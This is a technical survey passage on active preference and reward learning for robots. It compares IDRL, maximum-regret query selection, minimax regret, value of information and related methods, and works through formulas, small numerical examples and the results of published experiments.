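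Even so, IDRL with one update had lower regret than all three other methods, probably because a few rough candidates are enough to identify which parts of the corridor matter at first. Lindner and colleagues observed that IDRL with regular updates first queried clips near the starting position, then moved on to other regions as the learned policy improved. The other methods queried the whole corridor from the start. A system that never updates its candidates stays focused on the regions it started with.

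The higher regret with an old set could come from questions about outdated policies or from good policies that never appear. The experiment does not separate these causes, because the system considers up to 100 policies with 20 updates of five draws each, but only five with one update. A test with 100 draws at the start and no updates would help to tell them apart.

Even with one update, IDRL takes several times as long as the other methods. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to the extra calculations needed to score the questions.

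The neural-network version further reduces computation by keeping only three candidates and never training them from scratch. At each update it draws three new reward functions and continues to train the existing policies on them. Each candidate gets 10 million simulator steps in total, however many updates there are. Lindner and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000 updates on one simulated robot, and 100 gave the best result. More updates keep the set closer to the current posterior but leave each policy less time to learn its new reward function, so the policy may not be the best one for any reward function. This version takes about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the methods without candidate policies.

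### Sets computed in advance

A system can avoid repeated planning by computing a large set of policies before the first question. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) sampled 200 weight vectors for a driving simulator and found the best path for each, which gave 40,000 ordered pairs of paths. They never added to this list. They scored each pair by multiplying its regret by the posterior probabilities of the two weight vectors, so a path that no longer fitted the answers lost its influence but stayed on the list. An old set therefore does less harm here than it would in IDRL, where every policy in the set counts equally.

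The greater risk is that the list of 200 weight vectors will stop covering the region that contains the true weights. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining vectors, only one or two would be left after seven answers, and probably none after ten.

In practice a short list can cover more than this suggests, because many weight vectors share a best path. When Wilde and colleagues sampled 3,000 weight vectors in the driving simulator, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the costs of the resulting paths clustered around a few values. In a navigation task with 19 weights, their lists contained between 5 and 32 paths. Their goals for future work still included methods that do not need sampled weights and paths.

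Lindner and colleagues used a similar list for their own driving experiment. They drew 200 reward functions from the prior, computed a policy for each, and let the system ask about any pair of these policies. If the list contained a better policy than the one the planner had found, the system used the one from the list instead.

### Candidate policies and candidate queries

The candidate policies are separate from the candidate queries, the questions IDRL can ask. In the original food example, the robot can ask about the pear even though neither route reaches it.

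In the corridor experiments, the clips came from a separate exploration policy that moved along the whole corridor. If the candidate set lacked a good policy, IDRL could misjudge which clips were useful, but the useful clips were still available. The neural-network version takes its clips from the current best policy and the three candidates. A missing policy can do more damage here, because the system doesn't compare its return with the others' and often has no clip of what it would do. The clips from the candidates also give IDRL an advantage over the competing methods, which don't have them, so Lindner and colleagues also ran a version without them.

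Wilde and colleagues use one list for both purposes, since every question compares two of the sampled paths. Their tests also show how much the list of questions can affect a comparison between rules. They first let the information-gain rule choose from 500,000 pairs of random paths. In the driving simulator, giving the rule optimal paths instead made no difference. In the navigation task, it did very poorly with random paths, so they gave both rules the same list.

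*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how much the available questions matter. Its system has only recordings of past behaviour and cannot try out actions. In a task with a handful of states, every recorded trajectory passes through a state with a negative reward, so comparing two of them reveals little about that state. The system learns a model of the environment from the recordings and uses it to simulate its candidate policies, so it can compare a trajectory that enters the bad state with one that avoids it. It came within 20 points of the best score on a 100-point scale after 4 comparisons, while a rule that picked the most uncertain comparison from the recordings needed 30.

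### Ruling policies out

Random draws can miss a good policy. Some later methods instead start with all policies and remove those that are clearly worse. *Dueling RL* (2021) shrinks this set as answers accumulate and proves that the optimal policy remains in it. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) keeps a policy if its estimated probability of being preferred, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is at least one half against every other policy.

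Suppose a test of this kind is applied to the difference in return and removes any policy that is more than two standard deviations behind. It would remove the corn route when that route trails by 3 with a variance of 2, which puts it 2.12 standard deviations behind. It would always keep a policy with a 10% chance of beating its only rival, because that policy is only 1.28 standard deviations behind, whereas five random draws would miss it more often than not.

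*Human-in-the-loop* then selects the two remaining policies with the greatest uncertainty between them, much like the first step of IDRL. A method can therefore select pairs by uncertainty alone and still have a guarantee, provided that the clearly worse policies have already been removed from the set.

Such a set is hard to compute because the test compares every policy with every other, and even a small grid has far too many policies for that. Pace and colleagues found the construction in *Human-in-the-loop* infeasible. They replaced it with a simpler one to test the method, and warned that its guarantees might no longer hold.

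Their own method has a similar gap between theory and practice. In theory, the set contains every policy that is optimal under some reward function consistent with the answers, so with high probability it includes the best policy that the recordings allow. In practice, they follow Lindner and colleagues and keep one policy for each of five reward models. These models are neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, so a policy may not appear as often as its posterior probability implies. For one simulated robot, each policy gets only 20 further training steps per update.

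*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first uses recorded demonstrations to find a set of candidate policies that should contain the best one. It then asks only for comparisons between policies in that set, choosing pairs for which the preferences or the effects of actions are most uncertain. This avoids questions about policies that the demonstrations rule out, but it relies on the demonstrations being informative about good behaviour.

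The most recent of these methods, *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), can use a larger set with little extra training time. It also works from recordings, and its theory uses a set of plausibly optimal policies. The program replaces the policies with several value functions, which estimate the return that will follow from a given state. Each value function belongs to a different learned reward function, and the reward functions share all their network layers except the last. Increasing the number of reward functions from two to ten lengthened training only from about 1 hour to about 1.3 hours. If a policy has a 10% chance of being best, ten independent draws would still miss it 35% of the time, and reward functions that share most of their layers may be less varied than independent draws.

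With 10 questions per task, OPRIDE scored higher than IDRL on 21 of 24 simulated robot-arm tasks. Its larger set of candidate policies may not explain the improvement, because OPRIDE also changes how the final policy is trained, giving less weight to future rewards where the value functions disagree. Yang and colleagues also describe IDRL as seeking information about the reward function, but it seeks information about differences in return between policies, so it is unclear how closely their version of IDRL follows the original.

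## Choosing the pair of behaviours with the largest possible regret

IDRL picks the pair of policies whose difference in return is most uncertain. The maximum-regret rule of Wilde and colleagues instead compares behaviours that are each the best one for some user the robot might be serving, and picks the pair for which the robot would lose the most by mistaking one user for the other. The robot shows the person both behaviours and asks which is better, so each question is about the worst mistake it could still make.

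Wilde and colleagues designed the rule for robots that plan paths, and they use costs instead of rewards. A weight vector $w$ describes the user's preferences, and the cost of a path $P$ is the weighted sum of its features, $c(P,w)=w^{\top}\phi(P)$. The planner looks for the path with the lowest cost.

### The cost of mistaking one user for another

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and carries no risk. Route B takes 4 minutes but has a risk score of 3. Each route's penalty is its time plus $r$ times its risk, where $r$ is the weight the user gives to risk and is unknown to the robot. Route A's penalty is 10 and route B's is $4+3r$, so B is better when $r$ is below 2 and A is better when $r$ is above 2.

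| User | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 10 | 7 | B |
| r = 5 | 10 | 19 | A |
| r = 20 | 10 | 64 | A |

If the robot plans for the weights $w_P$, it takes the path $P$ that is best for them. If the user's true weights are $w_Q$, the best path would have been $Q$. Wilde and colleagues measure the regret of this mistake as a ratio of costs, where the usual definition takes a difference in return:

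$$\rho(w_P,w_Q)=\frac{c(P,w_Q)}{c(Q,w_Q)}$$

The ratio is 1 if the mistake does no harm. A robot that plans for $r=5$ when the truth is $r=1$ takes route A at a cost of 10 instead of 7, a ratio of 1.43. The opposite mistake leads to a cost of 19 instead of 10, a ratio of 1.90. Since the robot could make either mistake, the symmetric regret is the sum of the two ratios, $\rho(w_P,w_Q)+\rho(w_Q,w_P)$, which is 3.33 for this pair.

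Users with $r=5$ and $r=20$ both want route A. Both ratios are 1 and the sum is 2, the lowest possible value, although one user weighs risk four times as heavily as the other. Under an information-gain rule, the robot would still have reason to ask about this difference. It might offer a 22-minute route without risk and a 12-minute route with a risk of 1. The user with $r=5$ would choose the 12-minute route and the user with $r=20$ the 22-minute one, so the answer would help tell them apart. But the robot would take route A whatever the answer, because it is better than both of these routes for either user.

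On its own, the symmetric regret favours extreme users. Pairing $r=1$ with $r=20$ gives 7.83, and $r=100$ would score higher still, however unlikely such a user is. If people never made mistakes, the robot could discard every weight vector that contradicted an answer and search for the highest sum among the rest. To allow for mistakes, Wilde and colleagues multiply the sum by the posterior probabilities of the two weight vectors:

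$$\max_{w_P,w_Q}\;P(w_P\mid\mathcal{D})\,P(w_Q\mid\mathcal{D})\,\big[\rho(w_P,w_Q)+\rho(w_Q,w_P)\big]$$

The system treats the person as picking the lower-cost path with a fixed probability, set to 0.85. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each weight vector that agrees with the answer by 0.85 and of each one that disagrees by 0.15, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Finding the best pair among all possible weight vectors is a hard optimisation problem, so the algorithm works with a random sample:

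1. Draw a list of weight vectors and plan the best path for each.
2. Find the pair of vectors with the highest score.
3. Show the person the two corresponding paths and record which one they prefer.
4. Update the probabilities, and return to step 2 until the questions run out.
5. Return the best path for the average of the weight vectors under the final posterior.

Adding a third route shows how the probabilities affect the choice of question. Route C takes 7 minutes, has a risk of 1, and is the best route when $r$ is between 1.5 and 3. Suppose the list contains three equally likely users, with $r$ equal to 1, 2.5 and 5, who want routes B, C and A respectively.

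| Pair of users | Routes shown | Sum of ratios | Score at the start | Score after the person picks A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | B and A | 3.33 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 2.5 | B and C | 2.35 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 and 5 | C and A | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The robot first asks about A and B, the pair with the largest possible regret. If the person picks A, the probability of $r=1$ falls from 33% to 8%, and the robot next asks about C and A.

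The example also shows a flaw in the formula. If the person picks A again, $r=5$ has a probability of 83%. Pairing this vector with itself would score 1.37, while the best pair of different routes would score 0.27, so a robot that followed the formula literally would show route A twice. This happens because a harmless mistake has a ratio of 1, not 0. A program can avoid the problem by excluding identical paths or by subtracting 2 from the sum.

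The score also depends on the probabilities of two individual weight vectors, not on how many vectors share a path, and this is harder to fix. At the start, a path that is best for one of 200 vectors counts as much as a path that is best for 100 of them. The rule may therefore ask about the rare path if confusing it with another would cause large regret. IDRL tends to do the opposite, because its five Thompson samples would usually miss such a path.

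### Worst cases and equivalence regions

Wilde and colleagues took the notion of regret from research on shortest paths with uncertain costs. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, had already used a similar idea to choose questions about rewards, in work that they first presented at a conference in 2009. Their system keeps no probabilities. It stores only a lower and an upper bound on the reward of each action in each state, and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

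$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\mathbf{r}\in\mathcal{R}}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\langle\mathbf{f}^{\pi'}-\mathbf{f}^{\pi},\mathbf{r}\rangle$$

This is like a game in which the system picks a policy $\pi$, and an adversary then picks the rewards within the bounds $\mathcal{R}$ and the rival policy $\pi'$ that make $\pi$'s regret as large as possible. If that regret is 2, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 2, whatever the true rewards are. In the example with routes A and B, suppose the robot knows only that $r$ lies between 1 and 5 and has to commit to one route. Route A could fall short of the best choice by at most 3 and route B by at most 9, so the robot would take A.

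Regan and Boutilier's system asks whether a reward is above the midpoint of its bounds, so every answer halves an interval. It asks about the reward with the largest product of interval width and how often the chosen policy, or the adversary's rival policy, takes the corresponding action in the corresponding state. In the food example, this excludes the pear but leaves the cherry, because the rule weights each reward by one policy's visits rather than by the difference between the two policies' visits.

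Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. A rule that always halved the widest interval shrank them to 15.6%, yet reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem, where a system divided computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

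This is strong evidence that a system can find the best policy while most of the reward function is still uncertain. However, the simulated users never gave a wrong answer, and with fixed bounds a single wrong answer could permanently exclude the true reward. The exact calculation is also feasible only for small problems, although a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) allowed for wrong answers but did not yet use regret. They studied robots in industrial buildings, where users mark one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, and may accept a violation if it saves enough time. The system has to learn how much weight users give each rule. All weight vectors with the same best path form an equivalence region. In the example with two routes, one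 region lies below $r=2$ and another above it.

Their rule chooses the question expected to remove the most probability when the system counts each region once, whatever its size. They compared it with volume removal in 180 simulated trials of up to 30 questions, with users who answered correctly about 90% of the time. The new rule identified the right region in 70% of the trials, and volume removal did so in 40%. According to the researchers, regions differ greatly in volume, so volume removal often reduces the total volume a lot while hardly changing the regions' probabilities.

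Equivalence regions also have drawbacks. Wilde and colleagues proved that counting all the distinct best paths is computationally intractable, so the system must use a sample. In some tasks, every available question affects only a few regions, so learning is slow. The rule also treats two regions as fully different even if their best paths have nearly the same cost. This matters most when a robot can move continuously, because a small change in the weights may then alter the path slightly. The cost ratio avoids this last problem by measuring how much worse one path is than another.

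### Path error and weight error

To judge the result of learning, Wilde and colleagues use the path error, which compares the robot's final path $P$ with the user's best path under the user's true weights $w^*$:

$$\text{path error}=\frac{c(P,w^*)}{\min_{Q}c(Q,w^*)}-1$$

A path error of 0.43 means that the robot's path costs the user 43% more than necessary. Earlier papers on information gain and volume removal had measured alignment instead, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights. Wilde and colleagues turned this into a weight error between 0 and 1:

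$$\text{weight error}=\frac12\left(1-\frac{w\cdot w^*}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert}\right)$$

The two measures can rank estimates differently. For a user with $r=1$, whose weights for time and risk are $(1,1)$, an estimate of $r=0.1$ has a weight error of 0.11, but the robot still takes route B, so the path error is zero. An estimate of $r=5$ has a smaller weight error, 0.08, but the robot takes route A, so the path error is 0.43.

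Weight error has the apparent advantage that it does not depend on the scenario, and if it is exactly zero, the robot will behave correctly everywhere. Wilde and colleagues tested whether weight error or path error better predicts behaviour in new situations. They drew 40 random users for the driving simulator, made 200 estimates of each user's weights, and computed both errors in a training scenario. They then computed the path error in five test scenarios, in which the other car started from a different position.

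In this task, the path error in training had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in the tests, while the weight error had a correlation of 0.28. With more driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. Weight errors below about 0.01 led to the best path in every scenario, but a system seldom reaches an error that small after a few questions.

Neither measure predicted anything in a navigation task with new start and goal positions. Driving features such as speed and distance to the other car matter in every scenario, whereas each navigation feature concerns one area of the map. A robot that has learned to cross one part of a building may have learned nothing about the areas on its next route. For such tasks, a low path error in training does not guarantee good performance on new tasks. The flight-buying program had the same problem when the offers changed. These correlations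 support path error as a measure, but they do not show that choosing questions by regret produces rewards that transfer better, because the estimates did not come from either acquisition rule.

### Three simulated tasks

Wilde and colleagues compared the two rules, maximum regret and information gain, on three tasks, with 10 questions per run and 200 runs of each experiment. Driver is the three-lane driving simulator from earlier work and has four features. Extended Driver adds features such as distance travelled, acceleration and minimum speed. In Mobile, a robot crosses a building with 18 marked areas that the user may want it to enter or avoid. This task has 19 weights to learn, one for each area and one for travel time.

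The simulated users answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, so they made more mistakes when two paths were similar. The maximum-regret rule assumed a constant accuracy of 85%, so its model of the user was wrong throughout. The researchers drew the users' weights at random, and some users had odd tastes, such as wanting the car not to follow the road.

In Driver, choosing questions by information gain gave more accurate weights, but the two methods led to about equally good behaviour. Maximum regret had the lower path error from the second to the eighth question, and information gain had a slightly lower error on the last two.

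In the larger tasks, maximum regret ended with lower errors than information gain. In Extended Driver, information gain started better but improved little after the sixth question. Its final median path error was about 0.05, with errors of up to 0.2 in the worse runs. Maximum regret did better from the fourth question onwards, and after eight questions three quarters of its runs had almost no error. In Mobile, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, although a few failures kept its average error at about 0.05. Information gain still had an average error of about 0.15 after eight questions.

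Both rules estimated the weights poorly in these two tasks, and their weight errors did not differ in Mobile. So the better paths did not come from a more accurate estimate of the weights as a whole. The list of available questions does not explain the lead either, because the lead remained when information gain could also choose from optimal paths. In the driving tasks, the list of paths also corrected the optimiser when it returned a poor path.

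The maximum-regret questions were also easier for the simulated users. In Driver, the average probability of a correct answer was 0.94, against 0.84 for information gain. The figures were 0.96 and 0.92 in Extended Driver, and 0.99 for both rules in Mobile. The maximum-regret rule does not consider how hard a question is, but two paths with very different costs are usually easy to tell apart. When the probability dropped after several questions in Driver, the robot was often comparing almost equally good paths, which may mean that it had nearly finished learning.

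### Limits of the rule and a second implementation

The rule can only compare two whole trajectories, each optimal for some weight vector. This does no harm in the food example, because comparing the two routes is equivalent to comparing the apple with the corn, which is the best question available. In a long task, though, the person has to watch both trajectories in full, and their answer does not show which part made one better. The rule cannot use ratings or comparisons of short clips, so Lindner and colleagues left it out of all their experiments with simulated walking and swimming robots.

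The ratio is also a problem when the system works with rewards. In the driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues used 1 minus the ratio of a path's return to the best path's return, so that a harmless mistake scores zero. This works if returns are positive. If the best path has a return of −2 and another has a return of −4, the ratio is 2 and the regret is −1, so the worse path appears better. If the best return is close to zero, a small loss can produce a very large regret.

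Lindner and colleagues met this problem when they implemented the rule for their own driving experiment, which included negative rewards. At the suggestion of Wilde and colleagues, they replaced the ratio with the difference in return:

$$R(r_i,r_j)=G_{r_j}(\pi_j)-G_{r_j}(\pi_i)$$

Here $G_{r_j}(\pi_i)$ is the return, under reward function $r_j$, of the policy that is best for $r_i$. The change affects which questions the rule selects. Suppose every route in the first example began with the same 100-minute stretch. The differences in cost would still be 3 and 9, but the ratios would fall to 1.03 and 1.08, bringing their sum close to the minimum. But multiplying all of a user's weights by 10 leaves the ratios unchanged and makes the differences 10 times larger, even though the user wants the same behaviour.

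In this experiment, the rule did worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. They had not published their code, so Lindner and colleagues could not reproduce the original setup or find the cause, but suspected differences in the reward model, the driving environment or the acquisition rule. Lindner and colleagues had used a Gaussian process instead of the original constant-accuracy user model, but preliminary tests with the original model gave similar results, so that change is an unlikely explanation.

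The length of the weight vectors is another possible cause. Wilde and colleagues gave every simulated user a weight vector of length 1. Lindner and colleagues drew theirs from a Gaussian distribution, so some were much longer than others, and a rule based on differences tends to select pairs with long vectors. Neither group tested this explanation. The uncertainty affects any comparison of IDRL with maximum regret, because a poor result for the reimplementation may reflect the changes rather than the original rule.

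### Answers on a slider

A difference-based version did well in another study. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let users show how strongly they prefer a path by moving a slider between −1 and 1. In their model, the position of the slider is

$$\psi=\frac{R(P)-R(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two paths for this user. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how soon the user pushes the slider to the end, and values beyond −1 or 1 count as −1 or 1. If $\delta$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a difference of 2 moves the slider to 0.4. The system learns $\alpha$ along with the weights and allows for Gaussian noise in the position.

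The maximum-regret rule needs little adjustment for this kind of answer because it doesn't depend on what the person might reply. It can choose a pair of paths as before, with the probabilities now covering both $w$ and $\alpha$. Information gain takes more computation because it has to be calculated over every possible slider position for every pair.

The researchers simulated 284 users in a driving task with 10 features. They compared the slider with a simpler answer format, in which users could choose either path or call them about equal. Relative reward is the reward of the learned path divided by that of the best path, so 1 is perfect. Alignment is also 1 if the weights are exactly right.

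| Rule and type of answer | Relative reward, 5 questions | Relative reward, 10 questions | Relative reward, 20 questions | Alignment, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret, slider | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Information gain, slider | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Random questions, slider | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Maximum regret, three choices | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
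| Information gain, three choices | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Random questions, three choices | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

With the slider, maximum regret found good paths slightly sooner than the other methods, and after 20 questions it matched information gain. Its estimate of the weights was no better than with random questions. The early lead did not last with the three-choice answers, where information gain was slightly ahead after 20 questions. This is a weaker result than the original lead in Extended Driver.

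Learning from maximum-regret questions gave worse predictions of users' answers to new, randomly chosen questions than learning from random questions did. Wilde and colleagues attribute this to the rule's focus on near-optimal paths. Most random questions compare mediocre paths, and maximum-regret questions reveal little about those. A system that needs to predict people's judgements in general, and not just choose a path for them, should therefore use a different rule.

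### Little evidence from people

The 2020 paper ended with a call for a user study, but the slider study did not test this rule with people. In two experiments, with 18 and 14 participants, a robot arm learned to serve a drink from either random questions or questions chosen by information gain. Participants rated the behaviour learned by information gain at 4.2 out of 5, against 3.6 for random questions, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. It is still unknown whether real people find maximum-regret questions easier, as the simulated users did.

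The experiments offer some indirect support for judging a system by its behaviour. The robot predicted participants' later answers much better with the slider than with the three-choice questions, but participants did not rate its resulting behaviour significantly higher. The researchers suggest that 10 questions were enough to find the best trajectory in this task, so a more accurate reward function could not improve the behaviour further.

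Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) released *APReL*, a software library that makes the rule easier for other researchers to test and also includes volume removal and information gain. They include maximum regret as a benchmark because they describe it as a rule for finding the best trajectory, whereas the library is mainly for learning the reward function. Their version selects from a fixed set of trajectories and can compare only two at a time.

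Recent studies with people use regret to measure results, not to choose questions. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) reports regret for 101 participants as the difference in reward between the best trajectory and the one the robot would choose, averaged over all the reward functions the robot still considers possible. A robot can therefore have positive regret even if the single trajectory it would finally choose is the best one, in which case its path error would be zero.

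A study with real people can obtain the true reward needed for this calculation by fixing the desired behaviour in advance. *CRED* did this with 25 participants. In one task, the preferred behaviour was to keep the robot arm away from electronics. *CRED* scored the results by the correlation between the learned and true rewards, so even recent user studies differ in whether they measure the reward function or the behaviour.

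## Expected improvement, policy change and policy disagreement

Neither IDRL nor the maximum-regret rule works out what the system would do after hearing the answer. A more direct approach is to imagine each possible reply, find the policy that the system would then choose, and ask the question with the largest expected gain. This gain is the value of information, the expected rise in the return of the chosen policy from hearing one more answer:

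$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid\mathcal{D},y]\Big]-\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid\mathcal{D}]$$

The second term is the expected return of the policy the system would choose now. For the first term, the system updates its beliefs with each possible answer $y$, finds the best policy under those beliefs, and averages the resulting returns, weighted by the probability of each answer. The value is never negative, because the system can always keep its current policy, whatever the answer is. It is zero if no answer would change the choice of policy.

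### The value of rating the apple

With two policies and a Gaussian posterior, the value has a short formula. Let $m$ be the expected difference in return between the policies now, and $M$ the expected difference after the answer. Before the answer arrives, $M$ is Gaussian. Its mean is $m$, because the current estimate already averages over the possible answers. Its variance, $s^2$, is the amount by which the answer reduces the variance of the difference in return. In the food example, rating the apple lowers the variance of the difference between the two routes from 2 to 1.09, so $s^2$ is 0.91 and $s$ is 0.95.

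The answer helps only if $M$ and $m$ have opposite signs. The system then switches policies and gains $|M|$. Averaging this gain over the distribution of $M$ gives

$$\mathrm{VOI}=s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)-|m|\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$.

If the apple and corn routes are level, $m$ is zero and rating the apple is worth 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. If the apple route also passes an item known to be worth 3, the same rating is worth about 0.0002. The robot would switch to the corn route only if the person rated the apple below −3.3, and the probability of that under the robot's model is about 1 in 1,200.

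| Lead of the apple route | Chance that rating the apple puts the corn route ahead | Value of rating the apple | Value of rating the apple and the corn | Information about the difference from rating the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.30 nats |
| 1 | 15% | 0.072 | 0.18 | 0.30 nats |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.0062 | 0.041 | 0.30 nats |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.0002 | 0.0061 | 0.30 nats |

The value of information falls on its own as the lead grows, but the last column does not change, so IDRL must rule out the corn route through its candidate set.

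The value also has the same units as the return, so the system can weigh it against the burden of asking. If answering is as bad for the person as losing 0.01 of return, rating the apple is worthwhile when the lead is 1 but not when it is 2.

### Planning for every answer, one question at a time

The two-policy formula takes almost no computation, but the general definition requires finding the best policy after every possible answer to every possible question. A 10 × 10 grid has 4,950 pairs of cells, and each comparison has two possible answers, so choosing a single comparison would take 9,900 runs of the planner, whereas IDRL normally makes five. A system can avoid this by choosing only from a fixed list of policies, whose expected returns are easy to update, but the calculation then leaves out the benefit of any answer that would favour a policy outside the list.

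The value of information is also myopic, because it is calculated as if each answer were the last. With a lead of 2 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, rating the apple alone is worth only 0.0062, and so is rating the corn alone, so the robot would stop asking. But the two ratings together are worth 0.041, which exceeds their combined penalty of 0.02, so it should have asked for both. When the routes are level, the second rating instead adds less than the first.

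A single answer can be worth zero. Suppose the apple route leads by 1.5 in expectation, and the apple and the corn are each worth either −1 or 1, with equal probability. Learning that the apple is worth −1 cuts the lead to 0.5, and so does learning that the corn is worth 1, so neither answer alone changes the route. A quarter of the time, both happen and the corn route leads by 0.5, so the pair of answers is worth 0.125. A measure of information would still assign each question a positive value, because each answer reduces uncertainty about the difference between the routes.

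Looking two questions ahead would solve this particular problem, but the system would have to plan for every combination of questions and answers. Most practical rules therefore look only one question ahead and reduce the computation needed for planning.

### Comparing a new attempt with the best so far

The planning becomes much easier if every question compares a new attempt with the best one so far, and the system keeps the winner. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, developed such a method with swarm robots in mind. A person often can't write a reward function for a single robot in a swarm or demonstrate what it should do, but can still tell which of two attempts looks better. The method describes a trajectory by a vector $\mathbf{u}$, which lists the fraction of time that the robot spends in each kind of situation, and gives it a return of $\langle\mathbf{w},\mathbf{u}\rangle$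 for some unknown weights $\mathbf{w}$. It scores a new trajectory by its expected utility of selection, a criterion from research on online recommendation systems:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(\mathbf{u})=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\max(\langle\mathbf{w},\mathbf{u}\rangle,\langle\mathbf{w},\mathbf{u}_{\text{best}}\rangle)\big]$$

If the person makes no mistakes, this is the return the system can expect after the answer, also known as the expected posterior utility. Subtracting the current expected return gives the value of information. The current expected return is the same for every question, so subtracting it does not change which question scores highest.

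In the food example, when the two routes look equally good, an error-free comparison of them is worth 0.56, while a rating of the apple is worth 0.38. No answer could be worth more than the comparison, however detailed, because the robot has only two routes and the choice depends only on which is better, not by how much.

The robots' behaviour has too many dimensions for an exact average over all weight vectors, so Akrour and colleagues use one representative vector for each possible answer. The program first treats the new trajectory as the preferred one and finds the weights that fit this answer and all earlier ones by the widest margin. It then does the same for the opposite answer. The width of the margin also gives a rough estimate of each answer's probability. In artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, this shortcut came close to an estimate from 10,000 sampled weight vectors,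 but it became less accurate as the number of dimensions grew.

Akrour and colleagues then tested the method on two simulated control problems. In one, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the other, a program sets a cancer patient's drug doses over 12 months to keep both the tumour and the side effects small. A simulated expert compared the attempts. After about 15 comparisons, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration and needed two rounds on the cancer problem and seven on the car problem. A general-purpose optimiser had still not reached that level by the end of the tests.

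So about 15 yes-or-no answers could replace a demonstration in these tasks. But the control experiments did not test any other rule for choosing questions, so information gain, or even random choice, might have done as well.

### Would this label have changed the route?

*Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) does compare such a rule with information gain. In the paper, a robot photographs the seabed for a scientist on the surface and earns one point for every interesting picture. Only the scientist can tell which pictures are interesting, and the acoustic link is so slow that the robot can send only some of them during the mission.

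The robot describes each picture by its mixture of topics, such as terrain types and species, and predicts from this mixture how likely the scientist is to find it interesting. It also predicts what it would see along each possible route. To decide which picture to send, it goes through the following steps for every picture without a label:

1. Suppose that the scientist finds the picture interesting, and update the predictions.
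2. Plan a new route, and subtract the predicted reward of the old route from that of the new one, using the updated predictions for both.
3. Repeat this for the answer "not interesting".
4. Average the two differences, weighted by how likely each answer is.

The robot sends the picture with the highest score, which is an average over the possible labels. A picture scores zero if neither label would change the route. Jamieson and colleagues call this score regret, but Regan and Boutilier use that term for a worst case. The score equals the value of information if the robot's prediction before a label is the same as the average of its predictions after each possible label. This holds only approximately because the robot's reward model is a logistic regression that gives only a single best estimate.

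This calculation requires two plans for every unlabelled picture, which could mean almost 600 plans for one question late in a 300-step mission. That is feasible here because planning takes very little computation. The robot generates 50 random routes, each with five short straight sections, and picks the highest-scoring one. The same rule would be impractical if each plan required training a walking robot from scratch.

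The researchers ran 69,120 simulations, some on artificial maps and some on a map made from a photograph of a Hawaiian coral reef. They compared the regret rule with random choice, with sending pictures at regular intervals, and with a form of information gain that favours pictures whose labels would make predictions about similar pictures more certain. At every link speed, the robot collected at least as much reward with the regret rule as with any other, and up to 17% more than with the next best. The advantage was smaller when the link was fast enough to send nearly every picture, or so slow that the robot learned little before the mission ended.

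Even so, information gain produced a more accurate map of what the scientist found interesting. As in the maximum-regret experiments, better behaviour did not require a better model of the whole reward.

The test suits the regret rule in that the robot earns reward while it is still asking questions, so a label that improves the next few moves is worth more than one that would help later. The rule does not account for anything beyond the 25 steps of each planned route. Jamieson and colleagues recommend information gain for learning before a mission, because they assume the aim at that stage is an accurate reward function. If the aim is to choose a policy, their experiment does not show which rule is better, because it measured only the reward collected along the way. No real scientist took part, and the simulated robot moved and observed without error.

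### Looking for the highest reward

Expected improvement uses the same formula as the value of information in the two-policy case, but applies it to something else. It comes from Bayesian optimisation, the search for the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate. When Lindner and colleagues applied it to reward learning, they scored each possible rating by how far it was expected to exceed the highest rating so far:

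$$\mathrm{EI}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;r(s)-r_{\text{best}})\big]$$

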